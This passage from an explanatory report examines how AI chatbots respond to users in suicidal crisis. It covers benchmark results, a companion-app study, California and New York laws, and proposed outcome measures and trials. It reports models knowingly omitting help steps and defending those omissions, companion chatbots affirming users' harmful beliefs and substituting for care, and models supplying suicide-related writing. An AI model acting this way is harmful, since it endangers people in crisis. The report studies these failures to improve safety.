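Rein and colleagues also tested whether models left steps out because they couldn't do better. They showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had failed. They asked which was the better message to send and, given the criterion, which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could tell which reply met the criterion but did not prefer it. On steps for getting help, 39.4% of the models' explanations included an explicit argument that leaving the step out had been right.

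So the models' training seems to have given them a different standard for a good reply from the clinicians'. Some of the clinicians' preferences are open to dispute. Every list included a disclaimer about the limits of AI because the software that drafted the lists added one. Longer replies also tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The clinicians who wrote the protocol for Goel's study wanted replies under about 150 words for people in the most danger. Someone who can barely concentrate might not reach the phone number in a reply five times that long.

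The test has other limits. Most of the multi-turn conversations have three user messages, and the user's next message stays the same whatever the model writes. A panel of three AI models graded only the last reply, so the model got no credit for naming a crisis line two messages earlier. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the total score tracks clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

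#### Hints are harder

In other tests, too, models did worse when the danger was indirect. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) collected more than 2,000 messages from 12 public sources, sorted them into six kinds of mental health crisis, and rated the replies of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Scout on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. In the journal version, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) conclude that every model tested handled ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misread the user's situation. The tests used single messages, and two of the three models in the earlier version were small and cheap.

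The company mpathic tested six models in longer exchanges, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns designed by fifty licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Avoiding harm and helping were separate skills. According to GeekWire, GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding wrong responses but was not always proactive enough, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score.

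### When warmth affirms despair

A kind reply can do harm if it agrees with a harmful belief. The man in the example feels exhausted or ashamed and believes his family would be better off without him. A chatbot can accept the feeling without accepting the belief. If it tenderly tells him that both make sense, he may feel understood for the first time, but it will also have agreed that he is a burden.

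*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found the two together in companion apps, which offer users a character to befriend. The team, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI, tested the public versions of six products. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. Each person had one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 then checked every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as affirming harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones.

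| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character presented as a therapist did worse on this measure than the one presented as a bully. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps listened without judgement about seven times per conversation, roughly 60% of the general chatbots' rate. But their coverage of crisis referral was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When users had a plan, the apps shamed them less but affirmed their harmful beliefs more. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, but this didn't protect users either.

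The study found warmth and harm together, but it can't show that the warmth caused the harm or that a colder companion would have been safer. A single AI judge, from the same company as GPT-5.5, did all the marking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but not the judge's markings, and only two-thirds of them agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most when users had a plan. Differences as large as those between Replika and Claude are probably real despite these problems, but smaller ones may not be.

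A rubric can catch affirmation of this kind only if it scores helpful and harmful behaviour separately. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), which covers Transluce's evaluation, reports that the two increasingly occur in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support while supplying the suicide-related writing they asked for. This is progress, since older models were more likely to supply it without expressing any concern, but a judge who checked only for a hotline number would pass the reply.

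### What happens after the reply

VERA-MH covers only the text a model produces, not pop-ups or human intervention, so it would give no credit for Claude.ai's helpline banner or an alert to a trusted contact. Transluce obtained special access to study how the models that most evaluators test differ from the apps that people use, and Liao and colleagues used the apps directly. Even in the apps, a simulated user can't actually call a helpline or a relative.

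To see how much this leaves out, suppose 1,000 people in crisis write to a chatbot. All the rates below are invented, though the 10% rate for accepting help is consistent with the low uptake in several referral studies.

| | Starting point | Better detection | Acceptance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot detects the crisis | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| It offers help to those it detects | 90% | 90% | 90% |
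| They accept the offer | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| They get through to someone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| **People who connect, of 1,000** | **61** | **73** | **122** |

Raising detection from 80% to 95% would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would connect only 12 more people, compared with 61 more from doubling acceptance. If acceptance stayed at 10%, only 100 people would connect even if the chatbot detected every crisis and always offered help, and every call got through. The benchmarks concentrate on the first two rows, where the models in this example already do well.

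The simple multiplication leaves out some complications. People who hint are harder to detect and may also be less willing to accept help, in which case better detection would add fewer than 12 connections. Acceptance could also rise because the chatbot pressed people into calls they didn't want. Detection matters beyond referral too, because a model that misses the danger may say something harmful.

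Reaching a counsellor also doesn't always help. Someone may wait on hold, speak to a tired counsellor and hang up feeling worse. But the calculation separates the stages, so a company can see where people drop out.

### What the law asks companies to count

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 defines these as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, but it is less clear how far it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people use as companions and others use for tasks such as spreadsheets.

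Under SB 243, a company may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish the protocol's details on its website.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many crisis referral notices the company issued in the previous calendar year, how it detects and responds to suicidal ideation, and which protocols prohibit its chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions. Read literally, the last item favours refusing to discuss suicide, although a company could reasonably read it as a ban on encouragement and methods. The reports must not contain users' personal information, and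 the Office will publish the data.

New York's law requires a companion chatbot to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when it detects either. The chatbot must also remind the user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California's law, New York's does not require an annual report. Later amendments may have changed the details of either law.

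Both laws set a sensible minimum by requiring companion apps to mention a crisis line, and companies are free to do more. But the only number California will collect that resembles an outcome is the count of notices, which could mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of help.

Two hypothetical companies each have 100,000 users in crisis in a year. The first shows a phone number after every worrying message. It issues 500,000 notices, and 2,000 people reach a counsellor. The second has its model ask what is wrong and what kind of help the person feels able to seek, then show one notice and stay in the conversation while they make contact. It issues 100,000 notices, and 8,000 people reach a counsellor. If both publish only their notice counts, the first company appears to do five times as much as the second, though it connects a quarter as many people. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed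 Adam Raine to help more than 100 times shows how much one person could inflate such a count.

A high count could also alarm the public, since it suggests that many of a company's users are suicidal. A company worried about that has a reason to make its detector less sensitive. The count rises with more users, more distress, better detection, more false alarms or more repeat notices to the same person, and nobody outside the company can tell which. California could improve the measure with little extra effort by also asking how many different people received a notice, how many of them used the link, and how many reached a service.

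### Better measures and their weaknesses

#### Contact with another person

The most direct measure is whether the user talks to a human about the crisis within a day and within a week. One day is enough time to call a crisis line or a sister that night, while a week allows for a therapist's office that opens on Monday or a user who needs three days before they can talk about it. The day after the conversation, a company could send one short question asking whether the user has talked to anyone about how they were feeling. A friend should count as well as a professional.

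Many people won't reply to a follow-up question. Most participants in the first Koko trial didn't, and those who didn't would include anyone who had died or was in hospital. Some who reply will count opening a web page as contact. Others will count appointments with a therapist they were already seeing, so the question should be whether they told the therapist about the suicidal thoughts.

A crisis line could supply firmer numbers if the chatbot's link carried a code that identified the handoff design but not the user. The line could then count how many people arrived through each design and how many talked to a counsellor for more than a minute or two. Users would need to know about the code, because some people avoid helplines for fear of being traced. The count would miss people who dialled the number without using the link or called a relative instead.

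#### Distress and intent

A company could ask users to rate their distress from 0 to 10 near the start of the conversation, at the end and the next day. People tend to write when they feel worst, so most would improve over the next few hours whatever the chatbot did. The company would therefore need a comparison group to interpret the change. A pleasant conversation may also lower distress without reducing the intention to die. The company should ask about intent separately, since intent predicted later suicidal thoughts among Gould's callers.

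The questions should sound like part of the conversation. A user who discloses a suicidal thought and gets a rating scale in return may feel that nobody is listening.

#### Feeling dropped

Checking the text of replies can show how often the chatbot refused, but only users can say whether a reply felt like a refusal. A follow-up could ask them whether the chatbot had seemed to want to get rid of them. The people it hurt most are the least likely to answer, so a company should also look at how often users stop writing right after a referral. That figure covers everyone, but it is ambiguous, since a user might stop because he is hurt or because he is calling his sister.

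A company shouldn't try to reduce reports of feeling dropped to zero, because the easiest way to do that is for the AI never to mention anyone else who could help.

#### Reliance on the chatbot later

A month or two after the handoff, researchers could ask users whom they would turn to in another crisis, and whether anyone besides the chatbot knows about the last one. Time spent with the chatbot is a poor substitute for these answers, because it can fall because the user has recovered, switched to another chatbot, or died.

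All these measures involve keeping records on people in crisis. A company should collect as little of this data as it can, store it separately from advertising and product data, and let independent researchers do the follow-up where possible. Users may answer more honestly if the company that makes the chatbot never sees their replies. The researchers would also need a plan for responding to anyone who writes in a survey that they are about to harm themselves.

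### Comparing handoffs fairly

Several times a year, companies change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, usually for everybody at once. That leaves no comparison group, so if calls to crisis lines go up the following month, nobody can tell whether the change, a news story or the time of year was responsible.

A randomised trial would fix this. Every group should get at least the best response the company currently offers, so that nobody is abandoned. One group might get a crisis line's number from a model that keeps talking with them. The other would get the same, but the model would also ask what is stopping them from contacting it and offer to help write a message to someone they know. Assigning people by chance is fair because nobody knows whether the addition leads more people to get help or merely annoys them.

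Researchers should remove anyone who seems in immediate danger from the comparison and get them the fullest help available. An independent board should review the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group fares clearly worse. Researchers should assign accounts to groups, not individual conversations, so that the man doesn't confide in one chatbot on Monday and meet a different one on Tuesday. They should also count everyone in the group they started in, including those who left after one message, because leaving may be the harm they are looking for.

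Nobody should have to read a consent form during a crisis, so the company could ask all users when they set up an account whether they would take part in research on safety features. Those who agree will differ from those who don't, but the comparison between groups within the study would still be fair.

A trial would need a manageable number of people. If 6.1% of people connect under the old design, as in the calculation above, it would need about 350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 2,800 to detect a rise to 8%. If only 41% answered the follow-up, as in the first Koko trial, those figures would rise to roughly 850 and 6,900. ChatGPT has that many users in crisis in well under a day. A smaller app might need a year, or several companies could run the trial together. Deaths are too rare for a trial of this size to compare.

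A company that has already decided to release a new design to everyone can still release it in stages, in random order, as in Gould's 2013 trial of counsellor training. A chatbot company could switch on the new handoff in a few randomly chosen regions each fortnight and compare them with regions still waiting. This would test the handoff without taking away anything users already had.

Staging the rollout by region would also help get around the anonymity of crisis lines, which could report how many calls and texts came from each area without knowing who sent or made them. The effect might be too small to detect among all the other calls. The company would have to avoid changing the underlying model partway through. It would also need to warn the crisis lines in advance so they could add counsellors, because if the new design worked, the people it persuaded to call could otherwise face long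 waits.
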